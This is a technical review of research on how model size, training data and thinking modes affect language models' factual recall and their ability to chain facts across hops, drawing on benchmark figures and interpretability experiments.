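For energy, a well-covered topic, the gain from 70 to 700 billion parameters is about a third smaller than the gain from 7 to 70 billion. For school dropout prevention, a rare topic, it is more than twice as large. Studies of the same models would therefore report shrinking gains if they used only well-covered topics and growing gains if they used only rare ones.

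Larger models also recalled less famous work. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Among correct references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. A search tool would cost far less than a model of either size.

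Neither study controlled how the models were trained. Developers tend to improve their training data as they build larger models, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the data.

### Total or active parameters

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters appear to predict stored knowledge better than active ones. Across 41 such models, Li's fit has an R² of 0.67 with total parameters and 0.41 with active parameters. Part of that difference is an artefact because, as Benjamin and Lawrence point out, most of the active counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion, a range too narrow for any linear fit to have a high R². They found that the typical errors in predicting a model's size from its score were much closer, at a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

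Smith and colleagues plotted only total parameters, so they didn't test whether total or active parameters better predict the score. But two models in their results, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, both have 17 billion active parameters. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and scored 0.21, while Maverick has 400 billion and scored 0.61. Total parameters are still only a loose guide to the score. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.14, less than half the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with one-fifteenth of its parameters.

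### Knowing more without guessing less

A larger model might be more useful because it knows more facts, or because it is better at recognising which facts it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured these separately. They gave models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. They report three measures:

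accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions not answered correctly

index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.61 × 0.81), for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, for an index of about −6. Its index was higher because it usually declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

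Among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B had a better index score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often.

DeepSeek's V4 models allow a comparison within one family. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an index of −23 for V4 Flash and −10 for V4 Pro, with hallucination rates of 96% and 94%. These figures imply accuracies of about 37% and 43%. V4 Pro, which has five to six times as many parameters, was about 6 points more accurate but had almost the same tendency to guess. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an updated V4 Flash of the same size. Its index had risen by 7 points entirely because it hallucinated less, so training can evidently change the tendency to guess without adding parameters.

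The two measures can diverge widely in recent closed models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index of 46 implies a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11% and an implied accuracy of about 59%. Neither developer publishes parameter counts, so it isn't possible to tell from these results how much size contributed.

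### Three things that look like diminishing returns

When a larger model gains little on factual questions, the reason may be that accuracy rises only with the logarithm of parameter count, that the test has become too easy, or that the models were trained differently. These explanations lead to different conclusions about whether more parameters would help.

Under a logarithmic law, extra size keeps helping, but each further gain of the same amount takes a larger increase in size. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of size for three or more models from one family should rise in a roughly straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same data will look like a curve that is levelling off. Smith and colleagues found gains of 0.22 to 0.24 per tenfold increase in size within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, although they had only three to six models in each. The Qwen3 figure was 0.37, but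 its smallest model could barely do the task. That model produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

If a test is near its ceiling, even the gain per tenfold increase in size shrinks, because few questions remain for a larger model to get right. The simplest check is to score easy and hard questions separately. If size still helps on the hard ones, the test is limiting the measured gain. A researcher can also compare odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. In the formula for scholarly references, a tenfold increase in size always multiplies the odds by about 4.4. For energy, the odds rise from 0.47 to 2.1 to 9.1, although the gain in percentage points falls. If the odds grow by a smaller factor with each tenfold increase, an ordinary ceiling does not fully explain the result. Faulty questions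 complicate this check, since a test with wrong reference answers has a ceiling below 100%.

Benchmark makers change the questions when scores get close to the maximum. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, from its overall index and added AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience then removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed, so scores from the two versions can't be plotted on the same curve.

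Differences in training can hide the effect of size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 for its scholarly references, while Qwen3 8B, tested without thinking, scored 0.05. Qwen3 32B scored 0.29, so comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B would suggest that quadrupling the parameters slightly lowers the score.

Comparing models within a family helps, but different releases can still have different training. From Llama 3.1 70B to the 405-billion-parameter base model, the score rose by only 0.03, which looks like a plateau. Between the same two sizes, but from Llama 3.3 70B to a fine-tuned version of the 405-billion-parameter model, it rose by 0.26. A researcher should use models from the same release with the same later training, and ideally repeat the test in a second family. None of these checks is possible with only two models of unknown size, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in *KG-o1*.

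### From one fact to two

A logarithmic law for single facts does not predict shrinking gains on closed-book multi-hop questions, at least per tenfold increase in size. Suppose a model's chance of knowing any one fact follows Li's line, and that the facts in a question are independent:

| Parameters | Knows one fact | Knows both of two | Knows all of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38% | 14% | 2% |
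| 70 billion | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 700 billion | 69% | 48% | 23% |

For questions that need two or four facts, the step from 70 to 700 billion parameters adds more than the previous step. In practice the facts are probably not independent, since a model that stores facts about an obscure film is more likely to store its director too. If a model always stored either all of a question's facts or none, each step would add 15.9 points. So if larger models stop improving on closed-book multi-hop questions while their recall of the single facts still follows such a line, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

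## What more parameters do for chaining facts without written steps

A larger model stores more facts, but to answer a multi-hop question without written steps, it must also combine those facts inside the network. Extra parameters help only a little with combining facts in tests that rule out guessing and compare models from the same family. Some recent models do far better than GPT-4 did, but they differ from it in much more than size.

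### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer takes the internal state (a long list of numbers for every token so far), changes it and passes it to the next layer. To produce one token, the model runs through the stack once from bottom to top, in what researchers call a forward pass. The models in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) have 32 layers at around 7 billion parameters and 80 at 70 billion. A model can't return to an earlier layer during a pass, no matter how many layers it has.

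*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why this makes chaining hard. A transformer seems to store each fact in a few neighbouring layers. For the Batman question, it must find Christian Bale first and then look up his wife. That works if the fact about the film is in, say, layer 10 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 20. If the order is reversed, the model identifies Bale only after passing the layer that stores the fact about his marriage.

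Layer order can't be the whole problem, though. If a model stored its facts in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and more if it stored some facts twice. Accuracy would then be at least 50%, but many tests find much less. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B in stages, so that its lower layers learned the first fact of each chain and its middle layers learned the second. The model still answered two-hop questions no better than chance.

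They suggest that the bridge entity is also in the wrong form. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to output Hay, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. The internal state that makes a model write "Hay" may not be one that its later layers can use to look up Hay's birthplace. This would fit *Hopping Too Late*, which located the bridge entity in the early layers of models working on two-hop questions. According to Balesni and colleagues, the later layers often failed to use it.

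### What a written step changes

Writing down the bridge entity removes both obstacles. Once the model has written "Christian Bale", it processes the name as input text from the first layer, so every layer is available for the second lookup. The name also appears in the same form as in a direct question about Bale.

In a mathematical version of this argument, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with gates that count how many of their inputs are on. Written steps provably extend what a transformer can solve.

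Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, apply this to chains of facts. Suppose there are only five people and each relation is one-to-one, so that everyone has exactly one "teacher", for example, and nobody teaches two people. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) is true, then for some sets of such relations, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow chains of every length. But the result doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails. A model with 80 layers might well manage ten hops, so the result can't explain why models fail at two.

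The team also proved a more specific bound. If the words that each part of the network attends to don't depend on the entity in the question, then for some sets of relations:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each internal value, d the number of values in the state, and H the number of attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the proof, the number of different results that k relations can produce grows exponentially with k, so the network must carry a number of bits proportional to k from the relation words to the end of the question.

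The bound is extremely loose in practice. For GPT-2 small, with 768 values, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains longer than that.

The team's experiments are more informative about depth. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and tested them on new combinations of those facts. These are the accuracies, in per cent, where guessing would score about 2:

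| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Three hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Four hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The models needed roughly one more layer for each extra hop to exceed 90% accuracy. In a 12-layer model that had learned four-hop questions, changing the entity from the first hop had the strongest effect in the first layer, and entities from later hops mattered in progressively higher layers. The model was evidently looking up the facts one after another. Extra parameters provide this depth only if they add layers rather than widen existing ones. But models with 7 billion parameters already have about ten times as many layers as these small models needed for two hops, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be stopping them from chaining facts.

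### A stronger first hop but not a stronger second

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each hop separately inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity linking the two facts and Lula is the answer.

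To detect the first hop, they estimated from the model's internal state how strongly it was recalling Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with a phrase such as "a plagiarist of". If the original wording produced stronger recall, they counted this as evidence of the first hop.

For the second hop, they nudged the internal state towards Stevie Wonder. They checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% in each test. These are the shares of prompts with the expected effect, in per cent, for the layer where it was most common:

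| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the entity | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The smallest model showed strong evidence of the second hop for 10 of 52 question types, and the largest for 5. Some types worked well at every size, including questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem. As model size increased, the share of prompts that passed both tests rose from 38% to 43% when the team changed the relation, but did not rise when they changed the entity.

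Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues point out that this could explain why Press and colleagues found a constant compositionality gap. But the scores measure how often an effect goes in the right direction, however small, not how often the model answers correctly. The second-hop test also nudges only one layer at a time. The largest model has 80 layers and may spread the work over more of them, which would make the test less sensitive for that model.

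### Removing the shortcuts

Accuracy is a more direct measure, but only if the model can't guess the answer. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States. She was also born there, so a model could answer correctly without knowing that the year was 1984.

For their SOCRATES dataset, Yang, Kassner and colleagues dropped questions of this kind and used several further controls:

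- They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document.
- They asked each question again with the person or place missing, as in "In the year the person was born...", and excluded it if the model still gave the right answer.
- They excluded responses in which the model wrote the bridge entity or listed several answers.
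- They scored only questions where the model knew both single facts.

Without these controls, the success rate was about three times as high. With them, the best of 41 models succeeded on less than a tenth of the questions. The figures are percentages of the questions where the model knew both facts:

| | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 82.6 | 6.7 |
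| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 84.5 | 5.7 |

The overall figures are a poor measure of chaining in general, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. If the two types had equal weight, GPT-4o would score about 45%. The success on countries persisted when the team also checked for shared web pages with Google, so it doesn't seem to be an accident of the document search. The team suggests that training text mentions facts about countries together, or in chains, more often than facts about years.

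Larger models did slightly better within every family the team compared, including Mistral models with 12 to 123 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion. On questions where both models knew both facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their steps, and GPT-4o reached 92.8%. A larger model's advantage at combining facts may therefore barely show unless it writes out its steps.

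Even small models can occasionally chain facts. OLMo 7B's training data is public, so researchers could confirm that certain pairs of entities never appeared in the same training sequence. Among 110 questions about such pairs where OLMo had learned both facts at some point, it gave the right combined answer at some stage of training for 13. For 12 of those, it learned the single facts first.

### Facts taught for the experiment

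Teaching a model new facts can also rule out memorised answers. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 invented couples, covering who was married to whom and where one partner was born. They also trained the models on two-hop questions about 450 of the couples, with and without written steps. They tested the models on the other 243 couples with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

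All four models had learned the single facts and usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four were at chance, including GPT-4o, presumably the largest. The two open models didn't even come close, since they gave the right answer no higher probability than a randomly chosen one.

The result changed when only one of the facts was new. The team taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. The other fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, had to come from the model's earlier training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. It recalled the older fact only about 65% of the time, so it probably answered around 30% correctly when it could recall both facts.

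No shortcut could link an invented person to Odersky, so this result is some of the clearest evidence that models can chain facts internally. It also shows that tests with only invented facts can underestimate this ability. Llama had some success when both new facts appeared in the same training document, but it may then have learned a direct link between the person and the answer.

### Models trained from scratch

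Researchers who train a model from scratch know every fact and question it has seen. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer could learn to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions perfectly without written steps, but each extra hop took about ten times as many training questions. Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions:

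| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grows because each hop multiplies the possible combinations by 20. When the team allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well. Teaching shorter chains first also cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000.

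Extra parameters made almost no difference. On the smaller dataset, three GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters all needed the same amount of data:

| Four-hop accuracy | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 training questions | 9.2% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| 80,000 training questions | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The team ran the two larger models only once, but differences this small suggest that size had little effect, if any. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the result might not hold for models a thousand times larger.

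In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a size beyond which extra parameters stopped helping. They trained models on links from a knowledge graph and asked them to fill in missing links from ten options. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should infer that A is C's grandfather. They define the optimal size as the smallest at which a model's best test loss, a measure of prediction error, is within a small tolerance of the best loss at any size. Larger models could match this loss, but they got worse if trained for too long.

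The optimal size depended on how complicated the graph was. The team measured this with a quantity they call graph search entropy:

H(G) = N × (log λ + Hʳ)

N is the number of entities, log λ measures how many ways a path through the graph can continue at each step, and Hʳ measures how unpredictable the type of the next link is. The optimal model size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. The straight-line fit had an R² of 0.85 and came close to predicting the optimal size for a real graph with 14,505 entities.

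This doesn't mean that commercial models have passed their optimal size. The optimum rose as the team added links, entities and relation types, and the facts on the web form a far larger graph. The task also differs from answering a two-hop question, because the model has to infer the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, while the Batman question names both relations. The pattern was clean only when the team replaced names with random numbers, and the results were noisier with natural sentences.

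### Practice with the second fact

The amount of chained training data may matter less than which facts appear in it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. During training, some appeared in chained statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. The others appeared only in ordinary biographies, and so did their friends and enemies.

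In the best of nine versions of the training data, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about people who appeared in the chained statements. For people who didn't appear in them, its accuracy never exceeded 2%, although in the best version it knew 82% of the single facts about them. Statements that left the friend unnamed, as a two-hop question does, raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%, but statements that named the friend didn't help on their own. Model size made no difference for people without chained statements. With ordinary training data, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters got 93% to 94% of single facts right but only 1% of two-hop questions.

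Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can do this type of reasoning about a person only if it has seen that person in a chained context. The experiment with the Scala programmer suggests that this claim is too strong, since Llama got some answers right about the invented person without ever having seen them in a chain.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop training question. The model could handle a first fact that was new to two-hop questions, but it failed whenever the second fact was one it had seen only by itself.

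Their explanation is that, for a single fact, the lower layers do the lookup and the upper layers only pass the answer on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. The upper layers learn to do this only for facts that have appeared as the second step of a chain. When the team trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, supplied as internal states, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

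They also tried making the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the model ran through the same layers twice. The second lookup could then use the layers that had already learned the fact. The last column gives the range over four versions of this looped design:

| First fact seen in chains | Second fact seen in chains | Standard model | Looped models |
|---|---|---|---|
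| Yes | Yes | perfect | 99–100% |
| No | Yes | improves late in training | 97–99% |
| Yes | No | near chance | 74–97% |
| No | No | near chance | 54–84% |

Reusing layers in this way performs part of the function of a written step within the network itself. It also reduces the number of distinct parameters, so in this experiment a change of design improved results even though adding layers with their own weights did not.

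The same distinction fits the other experiments. The models failed on the people in the biographies and the couples in Balesni and colleagues' test, where neither fact had appeared in a chain during training. Llama sometimes succeeded with Scala's creator, a fact it learned from ordinary text that may well have mentioned it in longer chains. But nobody has checked this explanation against the training data of a large model. If it is right, more parameters would help mainly when they come with more text that chains facts together.

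### When the prompt contains the facts

Supplying the facts doesn't always make chaining easy. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. The test gave three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to one of them by birth year. For example, a model might read that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob shared her birth year, then have to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

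Guessing among the three years would score 33%, and almost no model reliably beat that. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which got about half right, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and the gain at 8 billion parameters is a hint of this. However, these models were trained only to predict text. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, which is the same size but was later trained on instructions, could answer some two-hop questions when the prompt contained the facts.

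### Newer models

The best evidence that models aren't generally unable to chain facts comes from a January 2026 test that used facts from ordinary training. One two-hop question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question was about the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. He died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

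The models had to give the answer immediately. These are the scores, in per cent, with the best prompt for GPT-4 and with filler text, explained below, for the other two:

| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the correct answers, because the steps connect unrelated subjects and training text would rarely mention the starting point and the answer together. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score less than 5%. Missing knowledge is also unlikely to explain many errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Most of the bridge entities are numbers, and in SOCRATES the best models of 2024 succeeded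 on only about 6% of questions with a year as the bridge. The improvement since then is too large to dismiss, even though the two sets of questions differ.

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contained no information about the answer, yet it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

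These results are compatible with the argument about layers. Each filler token goes through the same layers, so the model does more computation in parallel but gets no extra layers in sequence. However, the gain shows that the same model can look much better or worse at chaining facts depending on the prompt, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes.

Gemini's scores are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. To work around this, the tester wrote the start of the response, showed the model 20 examples and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The service that ran the model might still have hidden some reasoning, which would make the scores too high, but the tester put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. A limit of 20 output tokens left little room for hidden steps, and removing it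 barely changed the scores. Hidden reasoning should also have improved Gemini's results on four-hop questions. The unusual set-up could instead have lowered its scores.

Size may have contributed to the improvement since GPT-4, but these results can't show how much, because the parameter counts are unpublished and the training has also changed. Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A test of size alone would also have to use the same facts and filler for every model.

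Another result suggests that these models have enough layers for four hops. When the prompt contained a table of the possible facts for each step and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, without writing any steps. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling facts, but the model still had to make the four lookups in order. The difficulty at four hops therefore seems to be largely in recalling each fact from the weights early enough to use it in the next step.

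## Comparing thinking and non-thinking models of the same size

Writing down the bridge entity makes chaining facts much easier, and a short chain of thought is enough to do that. Training a model to think for thousands of tokens is worthwhile only if it helps more than a short chain of thought does. Measuring the difference requires two models of the same size that differ as little as possible except in thinking. Published comparisons mostly support reading (a) of the claim, that thinking helps at a fixed size, but the gains on multi-hop questions range from almost nothing to 28 points. Their results are mixed on reading (b), that thinking helps more than a stated multiple of the parameters. There is only indirect evidence for reading (c), that thinking repairs failures which a larger model without thinking still makes.

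### How closely the models match

Researchers have made these comparisons in four ways, listed here from the closest match to the loosest:

| Comparison | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, with thinking on and off | Qwen3-14B in its two modes | How well training prepared each mode; prompts, sampling settings and output limits |
| Two models trained from one base | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | The amount, content and method of all later training |
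| A distilled model and its instruction-tuned sibling | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | All later training, sometimes the starting model, and any facts in the teacher's traces |
| Models of undisclosed size | GPT-4o and o4-mini | Everything, including size |

When the same weights are tested with thinking on and off, the stored facts are the same in both modes, so scores can't be higher with thinking on simply because one model has learned more. But with thinking off, the model may do worse than a model of that size could do without thinking. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes, for example, that Claude with thinking off is not the same as Claude's base model, which outsiders can't test.

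The difference can be large. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ReEfBench*, gave 25 models logic puzzles that require no factual knowledge, such as inferring that Rex is a vertebrate because Rex is a dog and all dogs are vertebrates. In the hardest 100 puzzles, the conclusion is eleven inferences deep. The team recorded how deep each model's valid inferences went. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters exists both as a switchable model and as two separate models, one of which never uses the thinking mode:

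| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Average depth reached | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Switchable, thinking off | 5.7 | 1,000 |
| Switchable, thinking on | 8.5 | 4,100 |
| Separate non-thinking model | 10.0 | 3,400 |
| Separate thinking model | 10.5 | 16,800 |

Turning thinking on adds 2.8 steps in the switchable model, but the separate thinking model gets only 0.6 steps further than the separate non-thinking one. That non-thinking model also gets further than the switchable model does with thinking on. Fu and colleagues suspect that mixing long and short reasoning in training can harm a model, although the separate models may simply have had better training. The separate non-thinking model also wrote 3,400 tokens per puzzle, so its chain of thought was fairly long too.

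Models can also malfunction when thinking is turned off. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Program Retrievals*, tested Qwen3-8B with a method that alternates written reasoning with searches. Its average score over seven question sets was 9.2% with thinking off and 32.0% with thinking on. Most of this difference is probably an artefact, because with thinking off the model often got stuck in a loop until it ran out of tokens. Qwen3-4B, for which the paper reports no such problem, gained only 5 points with thinking on.

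Comparing two models trained from the same base matches the claim more closely than turning thinking on and off in one model, because the claim is about training a model to think. Developers rarely change only one part of the training, but when they do, as in one experiment described below, this comparison can be the better test.

Comparing a distilled model with its sibling is even less controlled, yet *KG-o1* relies on this comparison for its fairest result. In the study by Yu and colleagues, three models with similar knowledge failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of two-fact questions, and the one that failed most often had learned to reason by imitating traces. Evidently, models of the same size that have learned to think can perform very differently on these questions.

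Comparing unrelated models can be misleading. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 2 points below chat models on emotional support, and the researchers concluded that reasoning training makes models worse at it. They had to withdraw that claim after they switched thinking on and off within the same models, in 11 comparisons, and found no effect.

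### Qwen3 on Chinese questions

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* reports the largest gains from switching on thinking. In one of its questions, the model must work out when a Russian scientist died, given that he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Putin was first elected president. The year is 2000, and the scientist is Zhores Alferov, who died in 2019.

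The researchers asked each question in two ways. In one, the model received the sub-questions separately, with the correct answer to each step filled in before the next. In the other, it received only the full question. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. These are the percentages correct with thinking off and then on:

| Qwen3 model | Sub-questions, 3 hops | Full questions, 3 hops | Sub-questions, 6 hops | Full questions, 6 hops |
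|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 63.3 → 63.9 | 41.4 → 46.9 | 60.5 → 67.7 | 21.9 → 40.4 |
| 32B | 63.4 → 65.2 | 43.2 → 49.6 | 63.9 → 68.9 | 27.2 → 41.7 |
| 30B-A3B | 57.2 → 66.0 | 21.1 → 49.3 | 60.9 → 68.6 | 17.9 → 41.9 |
| 235B-A22B | 72.5 → 74.4 | 51.2 → 62.9 | 74.6 → 77.2 | 41.3 → 51.7 |

On the three-hop questions, all four models did better on the full questions with thinking on, but three of them scored about the same on the sub-questions in both modes. This fits the idea that thinking mainly helps models combine facts. The six-hop results fit it less well, because sub-question scores also rose by 3 to 8 points.

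The benchmark has 480 three-hop and 166 six-hop questions. Treating the scores as independent samples, the 95% margin on a difference between two scores is about 6 points for three-hop questions and 10 points for six-hop questions. The three-hop gains of the 14B and 32B models are borderline, while the other gains on full questions are at or beyond the margin.

With thinking off, the 30B-A3B model got only half as many three-hop questions right as the 14B model, although its sub-question score was just 6 points lower. With thinking on, it matched the 32B model. It uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so it may be particularly bad at combining facts without writing them down. Alternatively, it may have written less than the other models when thinking was off.

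These results support reading (a), with some doubt about the baseline. The researchers classify the non-thinking models as using short chains of thought, but also describe such models as giving concise answers with few intermediate steps. The models were apparently free to write steps but may often have skipped them. If so, some of the gain could come from writing any steps at all.

The results also support reading (b) when the larger model has about twice as many parameters. With thinking on, the 14B model beat the 32B model with thinking off by 4 points on three-hop questions and 13 points on six-hop questions. On six-hop questions, it also came within a point of the 235B model with thinking off. The 235B model has 17 times as many parameters in total as the 14B model, but only about 1.6 times as many are active for each token.

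Reading (c) also has some support. The 235B model without thinking answered more of the six-hop sub-questions correctly than the 14B model with thinking (74.6% against 67.7%), which suggests it could recall more of the facts, but it did no better on the full questions. Turning on thinking raised the 235B model's score by 10 points. However, the published figures are averages, so they don't show whether thinking corrected the answers to questions that a larger model got wrong despite recalling every fact.

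The researchers also tested separate thinking and non-thinking models from other companies, and report that the thinking models consistently did better on the full questions. In their table, however, the reasoning model GLM-Z1-air scored lower than GLM-4-air on six-hop questions (37.3% against 46.0%), although a difference of this size could be chance.

### Almost no gain on English questions

Kim and colleagues ran a stricter test of what long thinking adds. They asked Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason step by step in both modes, so the non-thinking baseline was a standard chain of thought. The models had to answer from memory. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent:

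| | 4B, off | 4B, on | 8B, off | 8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 18.6 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.3 | 24.2 | 27.1 | 27.8 |
| MuSiQue | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Bamboogle | 24.8 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| Average of three single-hop sets | 22.5 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 30.4 |

On the three large multi-hop datasets, thinking changed the score by less than a point in every case. The gains on Bamboogle were larger, but it has only 125 questions, so they amount to seven more correct answers for the smaller model and five for the larger. Thinking helped more on the single-hop questions than on the large multi-hop datasets.

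These results give very weak support to reading (a) and contradict reading (b) when the larger model has twice as many parameters. On all four multi-hop datasets and all three single-hop ones, the 8B model with thinking off beat the 4B model with thinking on. Reading (c) remains untested because the researchers didn't check which of the facts behind each multi-hop question the models knew.

The Chinese and English results may differ for several reasons. The English baseline included an explicit instruction to write out the steps, which may already have provided most of the benefit of thinking. The English model may also have lacked the necessary facts. With thinking off, the 8B model answered only 17% to 48% of the English single-hop questions correctly, while the models in the Chinese study answered 57% to 75% of the sub-questions correctly. If a model can't identify a film's director, thinking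 for longer about the director's birthplace is unlikely to help. The Chinese study also used larger models and more lenient scoring. Running both sets of questions with the same prompts and the same judge would be an easy way to find out which of these differences matter.

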